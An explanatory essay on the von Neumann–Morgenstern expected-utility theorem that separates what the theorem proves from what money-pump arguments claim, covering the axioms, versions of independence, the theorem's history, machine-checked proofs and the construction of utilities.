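# The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and money-pump arguments: what each proves

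## Preferences, lotteries and the claim to be judged

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the consequences of a choice are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theorem connects two ways of describing the preferences of an agent, meaning anything that has preferences and makes choices, between risky options. The first is a short list of conditions, called axioms, on how the preferences fit together. The second is that the agent ranks risky options by their expected utility, which is the average score of an option's possible results, weighted by probability.

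Many writers cite the theorem for a stronger claim, that an agent who does not maximise expected utility will throw away money or whatever else it values. Separate arguments address such losses, mainly using the money pump, a series of offers, all known to the agent beforehand, through which it pays for something it could have kept for free. The theorem and the money pumps deal with the same axioms and often appear on the same page in textbooks, so it is easy to credit the theorem with the conclusions of the money-pump arguments.

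### Outcomes and lotteries

Suppose someone is at an office drinks machine that serves coffee, tea and milk. The three drinks are the possible outcomes. An outcome here is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book defending such arguments, defines outcomes this way. If the person also cares about the price, coffee for 50 pence and coffee for a pound are different outcomes.

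The machine's tea button always produces tea, but its coffee button produces coffee three times in four and milk the rest of the time. Each button gives the person a lottery, which is a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes. The tea button counts as a lottery too, because it gives tea with probability 1. The probabilities are given, meaning that the person knows them and does not have to work them out or guess.

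Lotteries combine into further lotteries. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide which button to press, the toss is a mixture of the two buttons. The notation XpY means a mixture that gives X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. If X is the coffee button, Y is the tea button and p is one half, the chances are 3/8 for coffee, 1/8 for milk and 1/2 for tea. Only these final chances matter, however many stages led to them. Some people enjoy the toss itself. Poole and Mackworth, who call the relevant axiom "no fun in gambling" in their AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, reply that a taste for gambling belongs in the description of the outcomes.

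### Preference, indifference and gaps

A single relation between lotteries, *at least as preferred as*, is enough to describe what the agent wants. For any two lotteries X and Y, the agent's attitude is determined by whether X is at least as preferred as Y and whether Y is at least as preferred as X.

| X at least as preferred as Y? | Y at least as preferred as X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
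| Yes | No | Prefers X to Y |
| No | Yes | Prefers Y to X |
| Yes | Yes | Is indifferent between X and Y |
| No | No | Has a preferential gap between X and Y |

"Prefers", without further qualification, always means strict preference, as in the first two rows.

The last two rows are easy to confuse, since in both the agent prefers neither option. Improving one option very slightly tells them apart. Someone who is indifferent between two identical cups of tea will take whichever comes with a penny attached. If someone finds tea and cold milk too unlike to rank, the penny may well make no difference, because tea with a penny is better than tea but still neither better nor worse than milk. Completeness, one of the four VNM axioms, excludes such gaps. Whether it is a reasonable condition matters a great deal. The fact that an agent has to press some button does not settle the question, because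 people can press a button without having ranked the drinks.

### What a representation theorem is

Height is a useful comparison. One person can be taller than another, and two rods laid end to end can reach as far as a third, whether or not anyone has measured them. Measuring with a ruler assigns numbers that reproduce these facts: the taller person gets the greater number, and the numbers for the two rods add up to the number for the third. A representation theorem proves that such an assignment exists whenever the underlying comparisons meet certain conditions. Part of the assignment is convention, so the number is not itself a property of the object. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a pencil that is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long and has the same length either way.

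In the VNM theorem the comparisons are the agent's preferences between lotteries, and the numbers are utilities, one for each outcome. If a lottery gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then its expected utility is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o. The function u represents the agent's preferences if, for every pair of lotteries, the first is at least as preferred as the second exactly when its expected utility is at least as great.

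The formula requires much more than a ranking of the outcomes. If coffee has a utility of 10, tea 7 and milk 0, the coffee button has an expected utility of ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 0 = 7.5, which beats the tea button's 7. If tea has a utility of 8 instead, the ranking of the drinks is the same, but the tea button wins. So knowing only that the person likes coffee best and milk least isn't enough to determine which button has the higher expected utility. According to Schwarz, economists of the early twentieth century such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted for similar reasons that numerical utilities meant anything, since choices between drinks reveal an order and any numbers in that order would do equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern responded by looking at choices between lotteries as well. They proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms, there are utilities that reproduce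 all of those preferences through the formula, and the spacing between the utilities is no longer arbitrary.

### Dominated plans and exploitation

Nothing so far involves a loss, and describing one requires a few terms for what an agent does over a series of choices. A decision tree maps the choices and chance events that may lie ahead of the agent, and a plan is a choice for every point in the tree that the agent may reach. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, which criticises the use of the stronger claim in writing about advanced AI, defines one plan as dominating another if the second is worse in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none.

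The person at the machine now holds a cup of tea. A colleague announces two offers in advance. The first is a coffee in exchange for the tea and 10 pence, and the second is the tea back in exchange for the coffee and another 10 pence. Someone who accepts both ends up with the same tea and 20 pence less. This is a *souring* of the original tea, an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Refusing both offers therefore dominates accepting both. But accepting only the first costs 10 pence and yields a coffee, so refusing both does not dominate it if the person thinks coffee is better than tea in any respect.

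The colleague keeps the 20 pence, so this is also exploitation, meaning that the agent follows a dominated plan and someone else gains. If the coins had rolled down a drain, the plan would still have been dominated, but nobody would have exploited the agent. The difference is small for most purposes, and Thornley treats "exploited", "money-pumped" and several similar phrases as referring to the same phenomenon.

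These definitions exclude bad luck and poor information. A person who presses the coffee button and gets milk has had bad luck, and there may have been no available plan that dominated that choice. A person who loses money to a trader with inside knowledge was badly informed. A money pump is supposed to expose a fault in the preferences themselves, and a loss to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up from the start.

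### Two sentences that are not the same

With these terms in hand, here are the two claims.

- The theorem: an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if expected utility represents them.
- The stronger claim: an agent whose preferences expected utility does not represent will, at least in some situations, follow dominated plans.

The first sentence relates one description of a set of preferences to another. It involves no offers, sequence of choices or second party, and an agent could satisfy or violate the axioms without ever trading anything. The second sentence is a prediction about conduct. As Thornley points out, the theorem does not mention domination or exploitation. It implies that if expected utility cannot represent an agent's preferences, the agent violates at least one of the four axioms. To conclude that the agent will follow a dominated plan, we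 need the further premise that violating any one of them leads to such plans.

That premise is easy to overlook because of how textbooks present the axioms. A good example is an appendix by Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*. The book describes Pathfinder, a computer program that helps pathologists to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, and the appendix introduces decision theory to readers who are new to it. Heckerman's first lottery has the same shape as the coffee button: a 3/4 chance of a fortnight in Hawaii and a 1/4 chance of nothing. Five axioms follow, which Heckerman attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern and takes in a simplified version from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Roughly, they are that the agent can rank any two prizes and does so without cycles; that some gamble between a better and a worse prize is exactly as good as a middling one; that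 the agent can swap equally good things inside a lottery; that a greater chance of the better prize is better; and that lotteries over lotteries reduce to simple ones. (The count varies by author. Gustafsson and Thornley have four axioms, Poole and Mackworth six, because some authors bundle conditions that others list separately.)

Heckerman then calls the axioms compelling and presents a money pump as a strong argument for the first. A person who holds A, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, should be willing to pay a little to exchange A for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and a little more again to exchange B for A. The person then has A again but has lost the three payments. Heckerman adds, with a reference to Howard, "We can defend each of the axioms with arguments like this one".

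The next paragraph begins the proof of the theorem. The proof uses the first axiom to put the prizes in order, the second to find a utility for each prize, the third and fifth to turn every lottery into a gamble between the best prize and the worst, and the fourth to compare those gambles. Neither the proof nor the appendix's money-pump argument against cyclic preferences depends on the other. Yet someone who reads the axioms, the money pump and the proof in order can easily come away thinking that the theorem itself shows what happens to people who do not maximise expected utility.

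Heckerman does not explicitly make that mistake. If there were a sound money-pump argument for every axiom, the theorem and those arguments together would support the stronger claim. But the appendix contains only one such argument, and it covers only half of the first axiom. It works against someone whose preferences are circular, but not against someone who violates the axiom by being unable to rank A against B.

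Howard's chapter "Risk Preference", in the collection by Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, has a similar proof that also relies only on the axioms. Howard then gives an example of a violation that involves no trading. He sets the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1, and questions an imaginary person. The person judges an even chance of $0 or $100 to be worth $25, which gives $25 a utility of 0.5. An even chance of $25 or $100 is worth $40, which gives $40 a utility of 0.75. But the person also says that a sure $40 is as good as an 80 per cent chance of $100, which gives $40 a utility of 0.8. Howard traces the conflict to the axiom about greater chances of better prizes, because the answers together make a 75 per cent chance of $100 exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance. No single utility function fits all of the answers, which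 is the kind of failure the theorem is about, even though the person has lost no money.

Poole and Mackworth also defend transitivity, the condition that rules out cycles, with a money pump. They defend completeness on the grounds that an agent must act, so whatever it does amounts to a preference. They leave the reader to decide whether an agent that obeys all six of their axioms is rational in the ordinary sense. Schwarz goes further by dividing the argument for maximising expected utility into three premises. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the second is the representation theorem, and the third identifies the function in the theorem with what the agent really values. Money pumps are arguments for the first premise, so the theorem can be true whether or not they succeed.

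To judge the stronger claim, we need the exact wording of the theorem and then its proof, which shows what each axiom contributes. We also need to establish what it means for expected utility to "represent" an agent, since the phrase is weaker than it sounds. We can then test whether exploitability follows from the theorem alone. Any part of the claim that does not follow has to be supported by the arguments for the individual axioms, and each argument's premises need checking before anyone applies the conclusion to a person, a company or an advanced AI.

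## Stating the theorem: the axioms and the conclusion

The theorem concerns a non-empty, finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including those nobody will ever offer. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as preferred as Y, X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y means that the agent is indifferent between them. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
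|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as preferred as the other |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | "At least as preferred" carries over from one comparison to the next |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every p above 0 and up to 1 | Putting something better in place of one part of a mixture makes the mixture better |
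| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y and Y ≻ XqZ, for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 | A small enough risk of Z does not spoil X, and a small enough chance of X does not redeem Z |

In the last row, p and q must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If p could equal 1 and q could equal 0, the two mixtures could be X and Z, and the axiom would rule out no preferences.

The theorem reads as follows.

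> The relation ≽ satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number u(o) to each outcome o such that, for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as great as that of Y. If u is such a function, then v is also one exactly when v(o) = a·u(o) + b for every outcome o, where a and b are fixed numbers and a > 0.

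The "if and only if" covers two claims. The first is that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a suitable u exists. This is the harder claim to prove, and its proof constructs u. The second is that if some u reproduces the preferences, they satisfy all four axioms. So if the preferences violate any axiom even once, no u can reproduce them.

### Utilities without a fixed zero or unit

The second sentence of the theorem is the uniqueness clause. Mathematicians call v = au + b, with a > 0, a positive affine transformation of u. If the utilities are 10 for coffee, 7 for tea and 0 for milk, and a is 2 and b is 5, then the new utilities are 25, 19 and 5. Every lottery's expected utility doubles and then goes up by 5, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Fahrenheit temperatures are also a positive affine transformation of Celsius temperatures.

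The zero and the unit are thus conventional, but the person's preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps. On both scales tea lies seven tenths of the way from milk to coffee, because the person is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of milk. Squaring the original utilities gives 100, 49 and 0, which keeps the drinks in order but moves tea to just under halfway, so the squared numbers describe someone with different preferences.

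### A pattern that each axiom excludes

Suppose someone prefers a 70 per cent chance of coffee, with milk otherwise, to a 60 per cent chance, but has a preferential gap between tea and each of these gambles. Completeness rules out such gaps. Nor can the gaps be indifference, because if the person were indifferent between tea and each gamble, transitivity would make them indifferent between the two gambles, and they prefer the first.

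Cycles of strict preference are the best-known violations of transitivity, but transitivity can also fail without one. A tea drinker who cannot taste a difference of one gram of sugar may be indifferent between 10 grams and 11, and between 11 and 12, but may taste a difference of two grams and prefer 10 to 12. This violates transitivity, because 12 grams is at least as preferred as 11, and 11 as 10, so 12 should be at least as preferred as 10.

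A person might prefer coffee to tea, yet prefer a 10 per cent chance of tea to a 10 per cent chance of coffee when both gambles otherwise give milk. The 90 per cent chance of milk is the same in each, so independence requires the person to prefer the gamble with coffee. But if milk tastes worse to someone who has just missed a coffee, the gambles have different milk outcomes, and these preferences may not violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais constructed the most famous example of such preferences.

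Someone who prefers coffee to tea, and tea to a fatal allergic reaction, violates continuity if they also prefer tea to every gamble between coffee and the reaction, however small the risk. Refusing a one-in-a-billion risk is compatible with expected utility. If coffee has a utility of 10 and tea 7, the reaction only needs a utility below about minus three billion. But no number is low enough to justify refusing the gamble at every probability of the reaction, however small.

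### Which version of independence?

Authors state independence in different ways, and the differences affect what an argument for the axiom has to establish. The table uses the strong strict-preference version: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ. In the weak strict-preference version, if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≽ YpZ, so improving a part never makes the whole worse but may not make it better. In the biconditional version, X ≽ Y if and only if XpZ ≽ YpZ. In all three, 0 < p ≤ 1.

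The theorem is false with the weak version. Suppose coffee and milk are the only outcomes, and someone ranks lotteries by the chance of coffee but stops caring once that chance reaches 50 per cent. A 20 per cent chance is better than 10 per cent, while 50, 80 and 100 per cent are all equally good. These preferences are complete and transitive because they follow a numerical score, the chance of coffee capped at 50 per cent. They are continuous because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the score. They also satisfy the weak version. If X ≻ Y, then X gives a greater chance of coffee than Y, so XpZ gives a greater chance than YpZ and its score cannot be lower.

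Yet no utility function fits these preferences. The person prefers coffee to milk, so coffee must have the higher utility, and an 80 per cent chance of coffee must then have a higher expected utility than a 50 per cent chance. The strong version does exclude these preferences. It requires that, since coffee is better than milk, an even mixture of coffee with coffee is better than an even mixture of milk with coffee, but the person is indifferent between the two mixtures.

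The strong version and the biconditional are equivalent when the other three axioms hold, but without continuity the strong version can hold while the biconditional fails. For example, someone might be indifferent between coffee and tea and prefer both to milk. Between two lotteries, this person prefers the one with the lower chance of milk. If the chances of milk are equal and above zero, they prefer the one with the higher chance of coffee. These preferences satisfy the strong version. They violate the biconditional because tea is at least as preferred as coffee, yet an even chance of tea or milk is worse than an even chance of coffee or milk. They also violate continuity, since any increase in the coffee gamble's chance of milk, however small, makes it worse than the tea gamble.

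A money-pump argument for independence therefore has to target a particular version of the axiom. If it shows only that rational agents never reverse a preference between two lotteries when both are mixed with a third, it supports the weak version, which is not enough for expected utility.

### How independence came to be on the list

The four axioms differ from the original ones in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which do not include independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat utility there as a preliminary to the theory of games and describe their standpoint on it as "mainly opportunistic". They published their axioms in 1944 and added a proof in the second edition of 1947. One group of axioms puts utilities in a complete and transitive order. Another places a mixture of two unequal utilities strictly between them and includes a form of continuity. The rest are algebraic rules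 for mixtures, such as the one that reduces a two-stage mixture to a single stage.

The absence of an independence axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book confused readers for several years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) recount this history in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, using published papers and letters by the people involved. The book's closest condition to independence is that a mixture of two options ranks between them in preference. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that conditions of this sort were enough for expected utility, but the economist Paul Samuelson persuaded Savage in 1950 that they were not.

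Suppose someone scores coffee at 1, tea at 0.5 and milk at 0, and ranks gambles by their average score, but gives tea's probability triple weight in the average. Tea scores 0.5, and so does an even chance of coffee or milk, so the person is indifferent between them. Now suppose each is offered with probability one half, with milk otherwise. The tea gamble has weights of 1.5 for tea and 0.5 for milk, so it scores 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.375. The other becomes a one-in-four chance of coffee, with milk otherwise, and scores 0.25. Under this rule, a mixture of two options always scores between them, but replacing one option with another that is equally good can change how the mixture ranks.

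Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof is nevertheless correct, because they had assumed independence without listing it. In the modern reading, what they call a utility is a whole class of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, rather than a number or a single lottery, and they mix these classes directly. If [X] is the class that contains X, the mixture of [X] and [Z] is supposed to be [XpZ]. But this defines a single class only if the result is the same whichever member of [X] is used. In the example, tea and the even gamble on coffee belong to one class. Mixing that class half and half with milk must produce a single class, so the two resulting gambles have to be equally good. The general requirement, that XpZ ∼ YpZ whenever X ∼ Y, is the indifference version of independence.

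Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this step with adding masses in physics, where one must also assume that replacing an object with another of equal mass leaves the combined mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker object that experiments have established the assumption about masses, whereas research on risky choice has amply shown that people's preferences do not always satisfy the corresponding assumption.

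Norman Dalkey explained the hidden assumption in 1949, but his paper went largely unnoticed, and the first published explanation came from Edmond Malinvaud in 1952. By then the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash had both stated independence as an axiom in its own right, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed to have invented it. Peter Wakker (2015) reports in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* that when they met in 1998, Nash recalled thinking the condition was already known. Many later writers credited Samuelson, who had learned of it from Marschak.

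Savage first persuaded Samuelson to accept the independence axiom with a "book-making" argument, one of a family of arguments about losing bets. In the summer of 1950 Samuelson found a reason he considered more convincing. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but the two branches of a mixture are mutually exclusive, so the agent never has both and neither can add to the other's value. Both arguments are reasons to adopt the axiom. The theorem assumes the axiom, so its content doesn't depend on which argument one accepts.

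In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave a more economical version of the theorem that applies to any collection of objects that can be mixed in the way lotteries can. They assumed the indifference version of independence only for even mixtures, with p equal to one half, and compensated for this weaker assumption with a stronger continuity axiom. The form with strict preferences in the table above goes back to Jensen in 1967, and Fishburn and Wakker call it the most popular today.

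### What the machine-checked versions assume

Because the theorem's history includes a hidden assumption, it is a good candidate for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and hypotheses. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their main theorem assumes that the set of outcomes is finite and nonempty. It states that a relation is a "rational preference" (complete and transitive), independent and continuous if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value represents it. The main theorem has no uniqueness clause, but a separate lemma shows that multiplying the utilities by a positive number does not change the preference they represent.

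Their independence axiom is the biconditional. Their continuity axiom is that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then some mixture of X and Z (possibly X or Z itself) is exactly as good as Y. This differs from the table, but the two sets of axioms are equivalent as wholes, because each holds exactly when a suitable u exists.

The independence axiom needs both directions of its biconditional. Suppose someone prefers coffee for certain to everything else and is indifferent between all lotteries with any chance of milk. If X ≽ Y, then XpZ ≽ YpZ, so the forward direction holds. Continuity also holds, because with only two levels of preference, a lottery ranked between two others is always as good as one of them. But the converse fails. An even mixture of milk with milk is just milk, which is at least as preferred as an even mixture of coffee with milk, yet milk is not at least as preferred as coffee. An axiom with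 only the forward direction would allow these preferences, which no utility function represents.

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) presents a version for another proof assistant, Lean 4. Li states independence as two axioms, one for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that together they amount to the biconditional. Li proves the existence of u and its uniqueness up to positive affine transformation as separate theorems. The existence theorem proves only that the axioms imply the utility function, not the converse.

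Li's continuity axiom has a serious flaw. In both the text and the code, it says that whenever X ≽ Y, Y ≽ Z and X ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z, with both probabilities above 0, is strictly better than Y. If Y is X itself, this means that mixing X with something worse can produce something better than X. Li proves the opposite from independence a few pages later. The axioms are therefore consistent only if the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, so the existence theorem covers only such agents. Requiring X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, as in the table, removes the problem.

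As the flaw shows, the program can verify that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to read the axioms to see whether they describe the intended agent. The program also doesn't check the surrounding prose. Li gives Paris, Rome and a remote village utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and offers 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent set with a = 4 and b = 1. Rome should be 4 × 0.7 + 1 = 3.8. A value of 3.5 puts Rome five eighths of the way from the village to Paris instead of seven tenths, which describes a traveller with different preferences.

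### What the theorem takes as given and leaves out

The theorem takes as given lotteries with fixed probabilities. It does not explain where those probabilities come from or how an agent should form beliefs. Savage's later theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also assumes one fixed preference relation over every lottery on the chosen outcomes. It does not explain how the agent came to have these preferences or allow them to change over time.

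The theorem's statement omits many things that matter to exploitation. It has no time, so lotteries cannot be offered one after another. A two-stage lottery is treated only as the probabilities of its final outcomes, with no point between stages at which the agent could reconsider. The statement also includes no trades or initial possessions. Li comments beside the transitivity axiom that cycles would lead to exploitation through money pumps, but the Lean code for the axiom contains only three lotteries and the relation between them.

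The theorem also doesn't involve money, unless sums of money are among the outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that everyone in the economy is after money to simplify their study of economic behaviour, but the theorem applies equally to outcomes such as drinks. It also doesn't involve an opponent, although their book is about games.

Finally, the axioms include no rule for choosing. X ≽ Y describes how the agent compares two lotteries, and the theorem would still hold for someone whose preferences satisfied the axioms but who chose at random. Predicting choices from preferences requires an additional principle, such as never picking an option when a preferred one is available. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee cannot follow even that principle when choosing among all three.

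## Constructing the utility function from choices

The harder half of the theorem is that preferences satisfying the four axioms always have a utility function. The proof also gives a method for measuring one. The measurer compares each outcome with some simple gambles, assigns it a number, and then shows that these numbers determine every other comparison.

Suppose a raffle has four possible outcomes: a weekend by the sea, a concert, a dinner and nothing. A *ticket*, written BpW, is a gamble that gives the best outcome, B, with probability p and the worst, W, otherwise. Here B is the weekend and W is nothing, so a 70 per cent ticket gives the weekend with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise.

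### A best and a worst prize

The first step is to find a best prize by comparing the prizes two at a time and keeping the better one each time. Completeness guarantees that every comparison has an answer, and transitivity guarantees that the final prize is at least as good as those rejected earlier. There are finitely many prizes, so the process ends. The same method finds a worst prize. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* mentions only completeness here, but transitivity is needed too, because in a cycle every prize is worse than some other.

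In the example, the weekend is the best prize and gets utility 1, and getting nothing is the worst and gets utility 0. If the best and worst prizes were equally good, all the prizes would be equally good, and each could get utility 0. From here on, we assume the best prize is strictly better than the worst.

### A higher chance of the best prize is better

Some authors, including Heckerman, assume as an axiom that a higher chance of the better prize is preferable, but this follows from independence. For example, the weekend is better than nothing, so by independence an 80 per cent chance of the weekend, with nothing otherwise, is better than an 80 per cent chance of nothing, with nothing otherwise. The second option is the same as nothing, so the 80 per cent ticket is better than nothing.

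The 60 per cent ticket is equivalent to a three-quarters chance of an 80 per cent ticket and nothing otherwise, because ¾ × 0.8 = 0.6. The 80 per cent ticket can likewise be written as a three-quarters chance of an 80 per cent ticket and an 80 per cent ticket otherwise. The two mixtures differ only in the remaining quarter of cases, where one gives a ticket and the other gives nothing, so the 80 per cent ticket is better by independence. The same argument works for any chances p > q, with q/p in place of three quarters.

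This step uses no other axiom. Parsert and Kaliszyk likewise prove it in their machine-checked version before they introduce continuity.

### Finding the matching ticket

The next step is to find the ticket that is exactly as good as the concert. A measurer can first offer the person a choice between the concert and a 50 per cent ticket. If the person prefers the concert, the next question uses a 75 per cent ticket. If the person then prefers the ticket, the third question uses a 62.5 per cent ticket. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions locate the matching ticket to within a tenth of a percentage point. If the matching tickets are 70 per cent for the concert and 40 per cent for the dinner, the concert has utility 0.7 and the dinner 0.4.

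The proof also has to show that the person is indifferent at the turning point itself. Continuity guarantees that some tickets are better than the concert and some worse. Since higher chances are better, there is a dividing probability p* such that every ticket above it is better than the concert and no ticket below it is. Dean, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes with a short version of the whole proof, rules out a strict preference at p* in either direction:

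- Suppose the p* ticket is better than the concert. The concert is better than nothing, so by continuity some mixture of the p* ticket with nothing is still better than the concert. But that mixture is a ticket with a chance below p*, and no such ticket is better than the concert.
- Suppose the concert is better than the p* ticket. The weekend is better than the concert, so by continuity some mixture of the weekend with the p* ticket is still worse than the concert. But that mixture is a ticket with a chance above p*, and every such ticket is better than the concert.

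So the person prefers neither the ticket nor the concert. Completeness implies that they are indifferent between the two. Without it, they might have a preferential gap instead. Only one ticket can match the concert. If two did, transitivity would make them equally good, but the ticket with the higher chance of winning is better.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, uses an imaginary builder's preferences to choose a sealed bid for a contract. The job will cost $200,000. Work is scarce, so the builder would accept a loss of up to $10,000 to get the contract, and losing it is as good as winning it at a $10,000 loss. Both outcomes get utility 0, and a profit of $100,000 gets utility 1. The builder is indifferent between a sure $50,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $100,000 with a $10,000 loss otherwise, so $50,000 has utility 0.8. A sure $10,000 is as good as an even chance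 of the same two results, so it has utility 0.5. A higher bid earns more if it wins but is less likely to win. Fishburn multiplies the builder's estimated chance of winning at each price by the utility of the profit, and the product is greatest at a bid of about $206,000.

People's actual answers may not be this precise. Indifference can fail to be transitive, as with the tea drinker and the sugar. In Fishburn's example, a person is indifferent between a sure $35 and an even chance of $0 or $100, and also between a sure $36 and the same gamble, yet prefers $36 to $35. The procedure could then produce a single number only by ignoring some of the person's answers.

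### Replacing prizes with tickets

Some lotteries are not tickets, such as an even chance of the concert or nothing. The concert is as good as a 70 per cent ticket, but we can replace it with that ticket only if exchanging equally good parts leaves the whole equally good. Independence does not directly guarantee this, because the theorem states it only for strict preferences.

Fishburn proves that it does, with an argument credited to Jensen that runs roughly as follows in the example. Suppose the exchange made the lottery better, so that an even chance of a 70 per cent ticket was better than an even chance of the concert, with nothing as the alternative in both lotteries. By continuity, the ticket lottery would still be better after mixing in a small enough extra chance of nothing. This only lowers the chance on the ticket, say from 70 to 69 per cent, so an even chance of a 69 per cent ticket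 would be better than an even chance of the concert. But the concert is as good as a 70 per cent ticket and therefore better than a 69 per cent one, so independence requires an even chance of the concert to be better. If the exchange made the lottery worse, mixing a small chance of nothing into the concert lottery would lead to the same kind of contradiction. Since neither lottery is better, completeness implies that they are equally good. Fishburn gives separate arguments for the cases where the other part of the lottery is better than the concert or exactly as good.

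The biconditional version of independence allows the exchange immediately. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* uses this version, but it lets the weight p in the axiom be 0. Both mixtures are then the third lottery, so the axiom would imply that all lotteries are equally good.

After the exchange, the person has an even chance of a 70 per cent ticket, which is a 35 per cent ticket because ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. The dinner is as good as a 40 per cent ticket, which is better than a 35 per cent one, so by transitivity the person prefers the dinner to the even chance of the concert.

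The same method works for any lottery. If it gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, replace the outcomes one at a time with their matching tickets. Each replacement leaves the lottery exactly as good as before, and transitivity links the first version to the last. The result is a single ticket, whose chance of the best prize is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. The formula averages utilities because each utility is itself a probability of winning the best prize, and the average is the overall probability. Dean illustrates the step with two lotteries over the same two middling prizes. If the prizes are the concert and the dinner, a lottery with a quarter chance of the concert and three quarters of the dinner amounts to a 47.5 per cent chance of the best prize, since 0.175 + 0.3 = 0.475. The other lottery reverses the chances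 and amounts to a 62.5 per cent chance.

We can now compare any two lotteries through their tickets. If one has the higher expected utility, its ticket has the higher chance of the weekend, so the person prefers that lottery. If the expected utilities are equal, both lotteries match the same ticket, so the person is indifferent between them. This completes the first half of the proof.

Independence can also help people with comparisons that they find hard to judge directly. Fishburn's example is a choice between two gambles.

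| | $0 | $50 | $80 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | – | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Second gamble | 2% | – | 45% | 53% |

Suppose one gamble gives a 45 per cent chance of $100, a 45 per cent chance of $80 and a 10 per cent chance of $50. A second gives a 53 per cent chance of $100, a 45 per cent chance of $80 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. Someone may have no clear view about which gamble is better but be sure that an 80 per cent chance of $100 is better than a certain $50. Both gambles give a 90 per cent chance of playing the same lottery, which pays $80 or $100 with equal probability. The other 10 per cent of the time, the first gamble gives $50 and the second gives an 80 per cent chance of $100. A person who accepts independence should therefore choose the second.

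The construction needs a best and a worst prize, which may not exist if there are infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn's general proof instead starts with any two lotteries, one preferred to the other, and assigns a utility to every lottery ranked between them. It then repeats this for wider and wider ranges, adjusting the zero and the unit each time so that the utilities agree where the ranges overlap.

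### From utilities back to the axioms

The proof of the converse is shorter. Suppose the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u. Any two expected values can be compared, so the preferences are complete. The relation "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers, so the preferences are also transitive.

The other two axioms hold because the expected utility of XpZ is p times that of X plus (1 − p) times that of Z. Replacing Y with a better X in a mixture raises the expected utility by p times the difference between their expected utilities. This is positive whenever p is above 0, which gives independence. For continuity, suppose X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. As p increases from 0 to 1, the expected utility of XpZ rises steadily from that of Z to that of X, passing that of Y on the way. If X is the weekend, Y the concert and Z nothing, it equals that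 of the concert at p = 0.7. An 80 per cent ticket is therefore better than the concert and a 60 per cent ticket is worse, as continuity requires.

### Which other numbers would do?

Suppose someone proposes a different utility function v for the same person. The concert is as good as a 70 per cent ticket, so v has to give them the same expected utility:

v(concert) = 0.7 × v(weekend) + 0.3 × v(nothing).

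Once v has values for the weekend and for nothing, its value for the concert is therefore fixed, and so is its value for every other prize. In general,

v(o) = a·u(o) + b, where a = v(weekend) − v(nothing) and b = v(nothing).

The weekend is better than nothing, so the multiplier a is positive, and every suitable function is a positive affine transformation of the 0-to-1 scale. Any two suitable functions are therefore positive affine transformations of each other, which is the uniqueness clause of the theorem. If all the prizes are equally good, every suitable function is constant and the clause holds trivially.

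For example, 10u + 5 gives the weekend 15, the concert 12, the dinner 9 and nothing 5. The even chance of the concert has an expected utility of 8.5, which is still less than the dinner's 9. The concert still lies (12 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.7 of the way up the scale, which is its matching probability.

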